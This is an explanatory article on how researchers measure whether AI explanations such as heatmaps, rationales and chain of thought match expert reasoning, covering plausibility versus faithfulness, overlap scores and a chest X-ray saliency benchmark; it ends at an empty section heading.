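# Measuring whether AI explanations match expert reasoning in medicine and other expert tasks

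## What does it mean for an explanation to match an expert's reasoning?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that studies how to show people why an AI model gave the answer it did. The field exists because the most accurate models compute their answers using millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Here, an explanation is any output that a system or its developers offer as the reason for a model's answer. One common way to judge an explanation is to check whether it agrees with an expert's account of the same case.

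Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) receives a chest X-ray and returns "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.90. Software then overlays a heatmap that is brightest on the areas that supposedly mattered most to that answer. A radiologist, working separately, has outlined the diseased area, a cloudy patch low in the right lung, and the bright part of the heatmap falls inside the outline. The conclusion most people would draw, that the classifier and the radiologist reached the diagnosis in the same way, combines several claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

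### The forms explanations take

Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, suit images. The usual counterpart for text is a rationale, the part of a document that a person or a model marks as the reason for an answer, such as two sentences in a hospital note that mention fever and a cough. Models that work from tables of patient data often come with a list of weighted factors. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a heart disease model whose list puts weight on high blood pressure and cholesterol.

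Language models can also write out their reasoning step by step, before or with the answer, which is called chain of thought. For the X-ray, the chain of thought might be "There is a dense patch in the right lower lung and the patient has a fever, so pneumonia is likely." When asked to explain itself, a language model can also list the words that mattered most or give a counterfactual, which is a statement of what change to the input would have changed the answer (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*).

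Developers can combine these forms. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated the combination of a written report and a box drawn around the finding highest of the explanations tested.

Most heatmaps and weighted lists come from an attribution method, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Perturbation methods such as LIME repeatedly alter parts of the input, record the model's prediction each time, fit a simple model to the results, and use that simple model's weights as the scores. A language model generates a chain of thought as text, just as it generates the answer, without any such calculation.

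### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A classifier that diagnoses pneumonia is correct if the patient has pneumonia, regardless of the explanation it gives. In practice, researchers check the diagnosis against a label in a dataset. The label may come from a panel of radiologists or from software that searches old radiology reports.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. They complained that many researchers conflated the two or never said which one they were measuring. The terms still vary. Lago and colleagues write "fidelity" for faithfulness, while Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*,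 call plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness".

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people whether an explanation seems reasonable or by calculating its overlap with one that people made beforehand. Expert agreement is plausibility by a specialist's standard, measured by overlap with what experts marked or by use of the criteria they listed. The choice of standard makes a large difference. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scored heatmaps from two X-ray classifiers against a loose standard and a strict one. For one classifier, DenseNet-121, heatmaps for positive findings nearly always concentrated on the chest, and fewer than 3% did worse than a map spread evenly over the whole image. A layperson would probably accept such maps. But on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined,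 the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline only 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single representative point.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish, because no one can judge it by looking. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A radiologist who says a heatmap looks right is judging its plausibility. An explanation can also measurably help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

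They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no test. It is more useful to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

An explanation can agree with the radiologist, be faithful to the classifier, do both, or do neither, so the X-ray case has four versions. The classifier returns "pneumonia" in all of them.

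| | Faithful to the classifier | Not faithful to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the radiologist** | The heatmap covers the outlined patch. Blanking out the patch makes the pneumonia probability collapse. | The heatmap covers the outlined patch, but blanking it out hardly changes the probability. The output really depends on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. |
| **Does not match the radiologist** | The heatmap covers the marker in the corner. Blanking out the marker makes the probability collapse. | The heatmap covers the collarbone. The radiologist sees nothing there, and blanking it out changes nothing. |

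The marker in the corner is based on a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They scored classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network also identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and its heatmaps highlighted, among other regions, the small labels that mark left and right. The pneumonia classifier trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but only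 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Such a feature, which predicts the diagnosis in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease, is called a shortcut. Zech and colleagues could not fully determine which features their pneumonia classifier used. If it did rely on a label in the corner of the image, a faithful heatmap would highlight that label and so would not match any radiologist's reasoning.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) provides a milder, real example of the upper right cell. It describes PACE, a method that multiplies a classifier's heatmap by a second signal, which responds to unusual-looking parts of the image and which the classifier never receives. To find out what the classifier responded to, the researchers covered each square of a 16-by-16 grid in turn and recorded the change in the classifier's score. For all three network designs tested,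 PACE maps agreed better with radiologists' boxes under a lenient overlap threshold, but worse with the classifier's own responses.

The diagnosis can be right or wrong in any cell of the table. A classifier that relies on the hospital's marker will often be right, at least at that hospital. A classifier can also wrongly diagnose pneumonia when its heatmap highlights the same cloudy patch that the radiologist outlined, because the patch is actually a collapsed section of lung. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) calls an explanation misleading when it looks right but accompanies a wrong answer.

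Chapagai and colleagues tested whether anatomically sensible heatmaps tend to accompany correct findings. They measured how well the heatmap's concentration on the chest separated correct from incorrect positive findings, on an AUC-type scale where 0.5 means guessing. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the result was 0.484 for one classifier and 0.524 for the other. For DenseNet-121, it rose to 0.618 on X-rays from Hanoi, so the link between a sensible heatmap and a correct finding was weak and varied by hospital.

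### Two tests of faithfulness

If no one can see faithfulness, researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour, and the commonest way is to remove part of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with rationales marked by people, put this into two formulas. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives its chosen answer when it receives the full input x, and r for the rationale. Then:

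comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed, so higher values are better. Sufficiency measures how much confidence falls when only the rationale remains, so lower values are better, despite the name.

Suppose a classifier's 0.90 for pneumonia drops to 0.35 when a researcher blanks out the bright region of the heatmap, but only to 0.85 when the researcher blanks out everything else. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which are both good scores. Now suppose a second classifier also gives 0.90 and has an identical heatmap, but blanking out the bright region gives 0.88 and blanking out everything else gives 0.30. Comprehensiveness is then 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.60, which suggests that the output depends on something outside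 the bright region. The radiologist can't tell the two classifiers apart from their heatmaps.

Attribution methods give graded scores, so someone has to decide how much of the input counts as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They also ran the tests on randomly assigned scores to provide a baseline, without which the numbers mean little. For a classifier of film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.330.

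The same procedure can be applied to images. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, recommends covering the highlighted regions and measuring the drop in the prediction. But the researcher has to replace those regions with something. In a study of breast MRI, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the ranking of heatmap methods can change with the way the researcher alters the image. Lago and colleagues add that performance may fall after such an alteration for reasons other than the loss of what the model relied on. A grey square in the middle of a lung, for example, may lower performance because it makes the image unusual. DeYoung and colleagues offered their formulas as a starting point and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question, and it still seems to be one.

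### Why people compare explanations with experts

One reason to compare an AI's explanation with expert reasoning is that the comparison can reveal shortcuts. A radiologist can quickly see when a heatmap highlights a metal marker, and hospitals that display heatmaps beside predictions rely on someone noticing. Lago and colleagues argue more broadly that an explanation lets doctors compare the reasoning behind an AI output with their own clinical judgment.

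Trust is another reason to want explanations that match expert reasoning. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% of the physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and developers hope that explanations in familiar terms will make doctors more willing to use a system. But increasing trust also carries a risk, since half of the survey's participants trusted false AI diagnoses across all the explanations tested.

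Researchers also compare explanations with expert reasoning because they have nothing better to compare them with. No dataset contains the true reasons behind a classifier's answers, but a radiologist can produce an outline in an afternoon. The problem is worse with large language models. Agarwal and colleagues note that gradient-based checks are nearly impossible because the models are so large and many are proprietary. Jin and colleagues collect other arguments for the practice, including that people judge one another's explanations by whether they sound reasonable, and that a model with human-looking explanations has probably learned the right features. But they recommend against using plausibility to evaluate explanation methods.

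Judging explanations by their plausibility is nonetheless very common. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method. A third offered nothing beyond hand-picked examples, and 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Jin and colleagues, drawing on that review, count 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation and report that 68 of them (37.6%) used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. They also cite a study of 25 machine learning practitioners in which 32% chose their explanation method by plausibility. Far fewer papers involved experts. Only 22% of the 312 tested explanations on people, and 23% of those, about 16 papers, recruited experts in the relevant field.

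Medical researchers involve clinicians more often, but they may not test faithfulness at all. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies. Clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 of them. In 56, the researchers checked whether the explanation fell in a sensible anatomical place, mostly by eye; six studies used a formal measure of location. None of the 61 tested faithfulness.

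## How are experts' reasons recorded and compared with a model's?

Judging heatmaps by eye may be enough for a handful of cases, but it produces no number that other researchers can check. A formal comparison needs an expert reference, which records what the expert considered important, and a formula that scores the explanation against it. Changing how the reference is made or which formula is used can change the score substantially, even when the model and its explanations stay the same.

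### What experts record

On images, experts usually draw an outline or a box around the diseased area. This shows where they see disease, but not all their reasons for the diagnosis. A radiologist may diagnose pneumonia partly because the other lung looks normal or because the patient has a fever, and an outline can't record either reason. A box also includes healthy tissue at its corners. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, radiologists drew ellipses on chest X-rays and also recorded how certain they were of each finding, which captures a little more of their judgment.

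Some references don't record a diagnosis. For *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, the study team outlined the lungs regardless of which disease they contained. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* notes that a reference can also come from another AI model that performs the same localization task.

For text, annotators highlight the words that support the answer. The highlighting rules can partly determine which words they choose. For example, e-SNLI, one of the datasets DeYoung and colleagues collected, is about how two sentences relate. When the sentences contradicted each other, annotators had to highlight at least one word in each, but when the relation was neutral, they could highlight words only in the second. Highlights also leave out how the words combine and what the reader already knew.

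In long documents, labeling whole sentences as relevant or irrelevant is quicker than marking individual words, but it does not show which words in a sentence mattered. Even so, expert time is expensive. DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals to mark the evidence in 125 reports of clinical trials, and each report took an average of 31 minutes.

If a model works from a table of patient data, the expert can rank the factors by importance, for example blood pressure first, then cholesterol, then age. A ranking doesn't show how much more important one factor is than another, or that a factor matters only in combination with another.

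Written reasoning preserves the most, but people leave out what they expect the reader to fill in. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) had three raters judge human-written explanations from a dataset of common-sense questions. The raters found a valid line of reasoning in only 49% of them. That figure may not carry over from everyday questions to physicians' reasoning, but it suggests that a written reference may be incomplete.

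Eye-tracking records where radiologists look as they read and describe an X-ray as usual, without asking for their reasons. Researchers turn the recording into a heatmap of viewing time. But a radiologist may look at a region for a long time to rule something out. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read the same 41 chest X-rays and looked longest at the center, over the heart and lungs. A model's heatmap could therefore resemble the gaze record simply by being bright in the middle. The radiologists' gaze paths agreed only moderately with each other, with average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

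All these records describe individual cases. Researchers can instead ask experts for general criteria and check whether each explanation uses them.

### How instructions change the reference

Annotators can stop after one convincing sentence if they only have to mark enough evidence to justify an answer, but not if they have to mark all of it. In three of the seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues collected, the existing marks were closer to the first kind, so the team commissioned exhaustive marks for some documents. In film reviews, the marked share of the text was 7.45% in the original validation set and 19.10% in the exhaustive one. In clinical trial reports, it was 1.38% and 4.47%. The annotators and the sample of documents also differed, so the change in instruction may not explain the whole gap.

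When annotators mark only enough sentences to support an answer, a model may base its answer on another good sentence that they didn't need to mark. That sentence then counts as an error.

Experts may also know the answer before they mark an image. The chest X-ray collection ChestX-ray14 includes 984 boxes marking findings. According to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, a single radiologist drew each one after seeing the name of the finding, which software had extracted from the original report. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, four clinicians saw 27 spine X-rays, all labeled as showing a fracture, and marked where they believed it was. Giving experts the label ensures that their marks concern the same finding. But the marks then show where experts locate something they are looking for, and a radiologist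 who hadn't seen the label might have noticed something else or missed the fracture.

### Merging several experts

When several experts annotate a case, researchers have to combine their marks into one reference. Suppose three radiologists each mark 12 squares of a grid. All three mark the same 6 squares, exactly two of them mark another 6, and only one marks each of 6 more. The union, which keeps every square that anyone marked, has 18 squares. A majority vote keeps 12, and a rule requiring unanimity keeps 6. The same marks therefore produce a reference three times as large under the union as under unanimity.

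More elaborate methods give some experts more weight than others. The spine study merged its four clinicians' marks with STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses those estimates to compute the most probable outline. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) multiplies each annotator's stated confidence by an expertise score, which ranges from below 0.1 for someone with no medical background to at least 0.9 for an expert ophthalmologist. It also discards annotators who agree too little with the rest, and then any image on which the remaining annotators still agree too little. Experts differ partly because of experience, fatigue and specialty, and some of what this procedure removes is surely noise. But it probably also removes the hardest cases, which would make both the experts and the models look more consistent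 than they are.

### Scores for images

Write E for the squares that the expert marked and H for the squares that the heatmap highlights. The most widely used overlap score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (squares in both E and H) ÷ (squares in E, H or both)

It is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they don't touch. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that IoU favors heatmaps that cover the whole object, although a classifier may need only part of it. They proposed two scores that avoid this. Mass accuracy (in full, relevance mass accuracy) treats brightness as a quantity of heat and measures how much of it falls in the right place:

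mass accuracy = (heat inside E) ÷ (heat in the whole image)

Rank accuracy (relevance rank accuracy) ignores the amounts and uses only the order. If E has K squares, take the K hottest squares of the heatmap:

rank accuracy = (how many of the K hottest squares are in E) ÷ K

The simplest score is the pointing game, which comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). Each image is a hit if the single hottest point lies in the marked region and a miss otherwise:

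pointing game accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Medical studies often call this the hit rate. Names for such measures are inconsistent throughout the field. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), for example, uses "all saliency precision" for what is effectively mass accuracy. It also adds a much more lenient score, based only on whether the heatmap highlights any relevant part of the marked region.

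Suppose an X-ray is divided into a 10-by-10 grid of squares and the expert marks 12 of them. The heatmap's 12 hottest squares include 6 of the expert's. The two regions together cover 12 + 12 − 6 = 18 squares, so IoU is 6/18, or 0.33. Rank accuracy is 6/12, or 0.50. Ranking the squares at random would give an expected rank accuracy of 0.12, because the expert marked 12% of the grid.

Mass accuracy requires actual heat values. If the 6 shared squares hold 9 units each, the 6 hot squares outside the outline hold 4 each, and the other 88 squares hold 0.25 each, the total is 54 + 24 + 22 = 100. The outline contains the 6 shared squares and 6 faint ones, which hold 54 + 1.5 = 55.5 units, so mass accuracy is about 0.56. The hottest squares are all inside the outline, so the map scores a hit in the pointing game. If the faint background rises from 0.25 to 1 unit per square, mass accuracy drops to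 60/166, or 0.36, and the other three scores stay the same.

The next example uses the original heatmap, but a different expert outlines a larger area of 40 squares, including all 12 hot ones. The table compares the results, with ties between equally hot squares broken at random.

| Score | Outline of 12 squares | Expected by chance | Outline of 40 squares | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
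| IoU | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pointing game | hit | 0.12 | hit | 0.40 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Mass accuracy improves a great deal and IoU gets slightly worse. Rank accuracy hardly changes, although it was four times the chance level before and is now only slightly above it.

Real outlines vary in size just as much. *Look at What Matters* (2026) compares three collections of retinal photographs in which annotators had outlined microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The median outline covered 78 pixels in one collection, and 12 and 21 in the other two. The researchers found that enlarging the outlines in those two by up to 12 pixels on every side could change the localization scores, even though the model's maps stayed the same.

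Different scores also give different results on the same heatmaps. In Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, the hottest point of a brain tumor classifier's heatmap was inside the radiologists' tumor outline 27% of the time, but on average only 11% of the heat was inside it.

### Sorting cases by the kind of overlap

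A low IoU doesn't show whether the heatmap covers too much or too little. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, therefore add two scores:

ground truth coverage = (squares in both E and H) ÷ (squares in E)

saliency coverage = (squares in both E and H) ÷ (squares in H)

In the grid example, saliency coverage and ground truth coverage are both 6/12 for the smaller outline. For the larger outline, saliency coverage rises to 12/12 because every hot square is inside it, while ground truth coverage falls to 12/40. Boggust and colleagues combine these scores with whether the model's answer was right, which gives eight patterns.

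| Overlap | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

They tried the method with a dermatologist, who spent 30 minutes exploring a classifier that labeled skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the "sufficient context" group, the highlighted areas included artifacts that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. The dermatologist tolerated a few such images but, after seeing how many there were, said "I would discard the model." Picking images at random might not have exposed the problem. The dermatologist was more open to highlighted skin just outside a lesion, since cancerous cells can extend beyond the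 visible border.

Sorting can also reveal problems in the reference annotations. A machine learning researcher used the same tool on beer reviews they had studied before and noticed for the first time that some had incomplete or incorrect annotations.

The scores compare a human annotation with the output of an attribution method, so pattern names like "human aligned" overstate what the scores show about the model. Boggust and colleagues treat the faithfulness of such methods as a separate issue. If the method is unfaithful, a case can be labeled "human aligned" even though the model relied on something else.

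### Scores for words, rankings and written reasoning

For text, researchers usually compare individual words or word fragments, called tokens. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted tokens that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's tokens that the model highlighted. Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the physician marks 4 words, the model highlights 5, and 3 are the same, then precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67.

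DeYoung and colleagues also score whole passages, counting a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage is above 0.5. If the physician marks an 8-word phrase and the model highlights 5 of those words plus one neighboring word, the IoU is 5/9 and the passage counts as a full match. If the model highlights 4 of the 8 words and nothing else, the IoU is 0.5 and the passage does not count as a match.

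If an attribution method scores every word, the area under the precision-recall curve can measure its agreement with the annotator without a cutoff. Precision and recall are computed for the highest-scored word, then for the top two, and so on, and these values form the curve. Suppose a physician marked 2 words out of 10, and the method ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first marked word and 2/4 at the second, and their average, 0.75, is a common estimate of the area. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of words the annotator marked. For the film reviews, that would be about 0.07 with the original annotations and 0.19 with the exhaustive ones, so a result that is impressive against the original annotations could be mediocre against the exhaustive ones.

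For ranked factors, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With n factors and d as the difference between a factor's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a cardiologist ranks blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, age and weight in that order, and a model ranks age first and the rest in the cardiologist's order. Age has moved three places, and blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking have each moved one, so the squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. With five items, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.4. A swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as the same swap at the top.

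Written reasoning is the hardest to score. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that two texts share, and BERTScore compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. As Kunz and colleagues point out, a question can have many valid explanations that differ in reasoning as well as wording. A correct explanation will therefore score badly on these measures if its reasoning differs from the expert's.

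One study compared explanations of common-sense questions from two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version's explanations were more similar to the human references, with a BERTScore of 0.31 against 0.25, and raters more often judged them valid. But a second model that used the explanations to answer the questions did about equally well with either set (46.0% and 46.8% correct). Similarity to human explanations and favorable ratings were therefore poor indicators of how useful the explanations were to the second model.

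### Choices that are easy to miss

IoU and the coverage scores need a definite highlighted region, so researchers have to decide how high a square's value must be for it to be included. Boggust and colleagues kept everything more than one standard deviation above a map's average for one method and the five most influential image segments for another. Many heatmaps also have a separate value for each color channel, so Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging the channels and reported the best result for each attribution method.

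*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* shows how measured agreement with radiologists depends on the cutoff for a heatmap's hot areas and the overlap required for success. The study drew boxes around the hot areas of heatmaps from class activation mapping, a standard attribution method. When every pixel above half of the map's range counted as hot, the median box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's. A box of that size can't have an intersection over union (IoU) above 1/5.92, or 0.17. Raising the cutoff to three quarters of the range reduced the median ratio to 1.45. The higher cutoff raised the success rate from 53% to 59% when success required an IoU of 0.1, but lowered it from 14% to 6% when success required an IoU of 0.5.

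The rule for drawing a box can also affect the success rate. The box is conventionally drawn around the largest connected hot area. For PACE, the method that mixes a classifier's heatmap with a second signal, switching to the area that contains the hottest point cut the success rate from 64% to 42% at the lenient threshold. The same switch changed the rate for class activation mapping by less than one percentage point, so testing that method alone would not have shown that the rule matters.

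### Chance baselines and the human ceiling

Random squares are a weak baseline because what matters is often near the middle of the picture. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* includes a baseline that always points at the center of the image. It scored 69.5% in the pointing game on one collection of everyday photographs and 27.7% on a second collection with smaller and more numerous objects. Its score on the first collection dropped to 42.6% when the researchers kept only images with a fairly small target and at least one other kind of object. They also counted points within 15 pixels of an object as hits, which makes hits easier for every method.

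*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* uses a fairer baseline for chest X-rays. It changes only the position of the heatmap's own box, by shifting it, placing it at random or centering it, and uses whichever does best. For enlarged hearts, this baseline succeeded every time at a lenient threshold, presumably because the heart is in much the same place in everyone. Each of two standard heatmap methods beat the baseline on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the method, the classifier and the overlap measure. Without such a baseline, a success rate partly measures how predictable a disease's position is.

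Researchers estimate the human ceiling by scoring one expert against another, and it can be low. *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared two readings of 84 cross-sectional scans of the retina. The second reading reached an average F1 of 41.0% when scored against the first. The best model reached 31.2% on the same images, about three quarters of the human figure. The ceiling varied by condition, from 90.0% for holes in the macula to 15.7% for a thin membrane on the retina's surface, where the two readings often differed on whether the membrane was present.

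Averages can hide such disagreements. In *REFLACX*, radiologists who drew boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92, which is close to perfect, but these organs are easy to locate. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) scored overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is equivalent to F1. Of 2,394 skin images, 818 scored above 0.90, but in 23 the outlines did not overlap at all. Measures that cover only lesions found by both readers especially overstate agreement. *GazeXPErT* (2026), a study of cancer scans, therefore also divides the number of lesions that both readers marked by the number that either marked. If two readers measure 6 lesions identically but each marks 3 that the other doesn't, this agreement is 6/12.

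A merged reference can also inflate the ceiling set by human agreement, because each annotator is compared partly with their own marks. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared two annotators with the majority version of those annotators' marks and found an average F1 of 0.80.

The ceiling also depends on which expert serves as the reference. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* used a collection in which two groups of radiologists had outlined the same findings under the same instructions. The median outline from one group was 0.68 times the size of the other's. The radiologists beat their position control on seven of eight findings when the smaller outlines were scored against the larger, but on only four when the roles were reversed. The human ceiling is a useful benchmark but not a limit, because a model trained on many experts' annotations could match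 a particular reference better than a single colleague does.

### Scoring plausibility and fidelity separately

None of these scores uses the model's prediction, so they measure plausibility and not faithfulness. The two pneumonia classifiers described earlier, which have identical heatmaps, would get the same overlap scores.

Lago and colleagues build this distinction into their framework for medical devices, which has four criteria. Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, for instance when an image is made noisier or rotated. They measure plausibility with IoU or rank correlation. One of their tests for fidelity (faithfulness) replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have reflected what the model learned. Usefulness is whether clinicians work better or faster with the explanation, so measuring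 it requires a study with people.

They also suggest more than one level of expert reference. A lesion outline is the most direct reference, and eye-tracking can add the surrounding tissue that radiologists look at for context.

The framework's example applies two heatmap methods to a lesion detector for mammograms. Half of the 150 images contained a lesion, and because the images were synthetic, its location was known exactly and no expert had to draw it. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the model to see what they contribute, while Eigen CAM summarizes the model's overall activity. Ablation CAM scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity. The example shows how to report the two scores separately, but since the same method did better on both, it doesn't show how far they can diverge.

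Lago and colleagues describe such a divergence. Patient information printed in the background of an image can be a shortcut, like the hospital's marker on the X-ray, and a heatmap that faithfully highlights the printing has low plausibility. They conclude that developers should evaluate fidelity and plausibility independently. But they also require an explanation to pass consistency and then plausibility before anyone tests its fidelity. Followed strictly, this order would eliminate that heatmap at the plausibility step, even though it reveals what is wrong with the classifier. The framework sets no pass marks, so how often this happens would depend on the plausibility threshold each developer chooses and justifies.

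## How closely do heatmaps match what clinicians mark on medical images?

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions on chest X-rays. The heatmaps usually matched the outlines less well than a second group of radiologists did, but the gap was very large for some conditions and absent for others. Researchers still reuse the study's images and outlines.

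### The chest X-ray benchmark

The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford Hospital. Five radiologists had agreed on which conditions each X-ray showed. The ten conditions included an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, small lung lesions and "support devices", a category that covered tubes, pacemakers and similar hardware. The researchers left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis that an X-ray alone can't establish.

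Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three others, with 9, 10 and 18 years, outlined the same conditions under the same instructions to provide a human benchmark. They also marked the one point that best represented each condition. Both groups knew which conditions to look for.

The classifiers learned only from the names of the conditions, without any outlines. The researchers tried three network designs and averaged the heatmaps from several trained versions of each. Grad-CAM was generally the best attribution method. An image classifier produces a stack of small grids near its output, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each grid raises the score for a condition, adds the grids together using those strengths as weights, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the X-ray.

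Saporta and colleagues scored the heatmaps with IoU and with the hit rate, which is the pointing game described earlier. For IoU, they chose the cutoff with Otsu's method, a standard procedure for finding the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. Another method of choosing the cutoff gave similar results.

They then compared Grad-CAM on one design, DenseNet-121, with the human benchmark. The main comparison included only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly detected the condition. This kept wrong diagnoses from lowering the heatmaps' scores, since the radiologists had the labels and couldn't make such errors. Even so, Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

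Lung lesions had the largest gaps, with an IoU 76.2% below the radiologists' and a hit rate 65.9% below. Grad-CAM located support devices poorly even though the classifier detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969. Its hottest point fell inside the reference outlines only 35.7% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' points, and its IoU was 0.163.

Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two conditions, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The difference for consolidation was 56.1%. But Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any condition. Perhaps these two conditions have such vague edges that radiologists agree roughly where they are but draw the border differently, which would make the human IoU easy to beat. The radiologists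 overlapped most on enlarged hearts, and even there their average IoU was only 0.72.

### Why small and irregular findings did worst

Saporta and colleagues reviewed the heatmaps with a radiologist and found three recurring faults. Hot areas were usually much larger than the outlines and crossed clear anatomical borders. When a condition appeared in several places, the heatmap often merged them into one patch. And when the outline had a complicated shape, the hot area included a lot of healthy tissue around it.

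To check these impressions, they fitted the smallest rectangle around each outline. They measured elongation as the rectangle's long side divided by its short side, and irregularity as the share of the rectangle that the outline left empty. Both of Grad-CAM's scores were higher for larger findings and lower for more elongated or irregular ones. The number of separate patches had no significant effect on either score, but the gap between Grad-CAM's hit rate and the radiologists' was larger for findings with more patches.

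The researchers suspect that the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse resolution. Grad-CAM produces a grid of about 14 by 14 squares, which software stretches over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each square covers roughly 143 by 143 pixels. If a nodule measures 60 by 60 pixels and the hot area is exactly the one square that contains it, the IoU is 3,600/20,400, or 0.18, which is close to the best possible at this resolution. A straight tube 1,000 pixels long and 10 pixels wide crosses about seven squares, and if all seven are hot, the IoU is about 0.07. Resolution may explain much of the low IoU for support devices. It explains the low hit rate less well, because the hottest point can land on a tube even when the hot area is far too wide.

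### Heatmaps and the classifier's confidence

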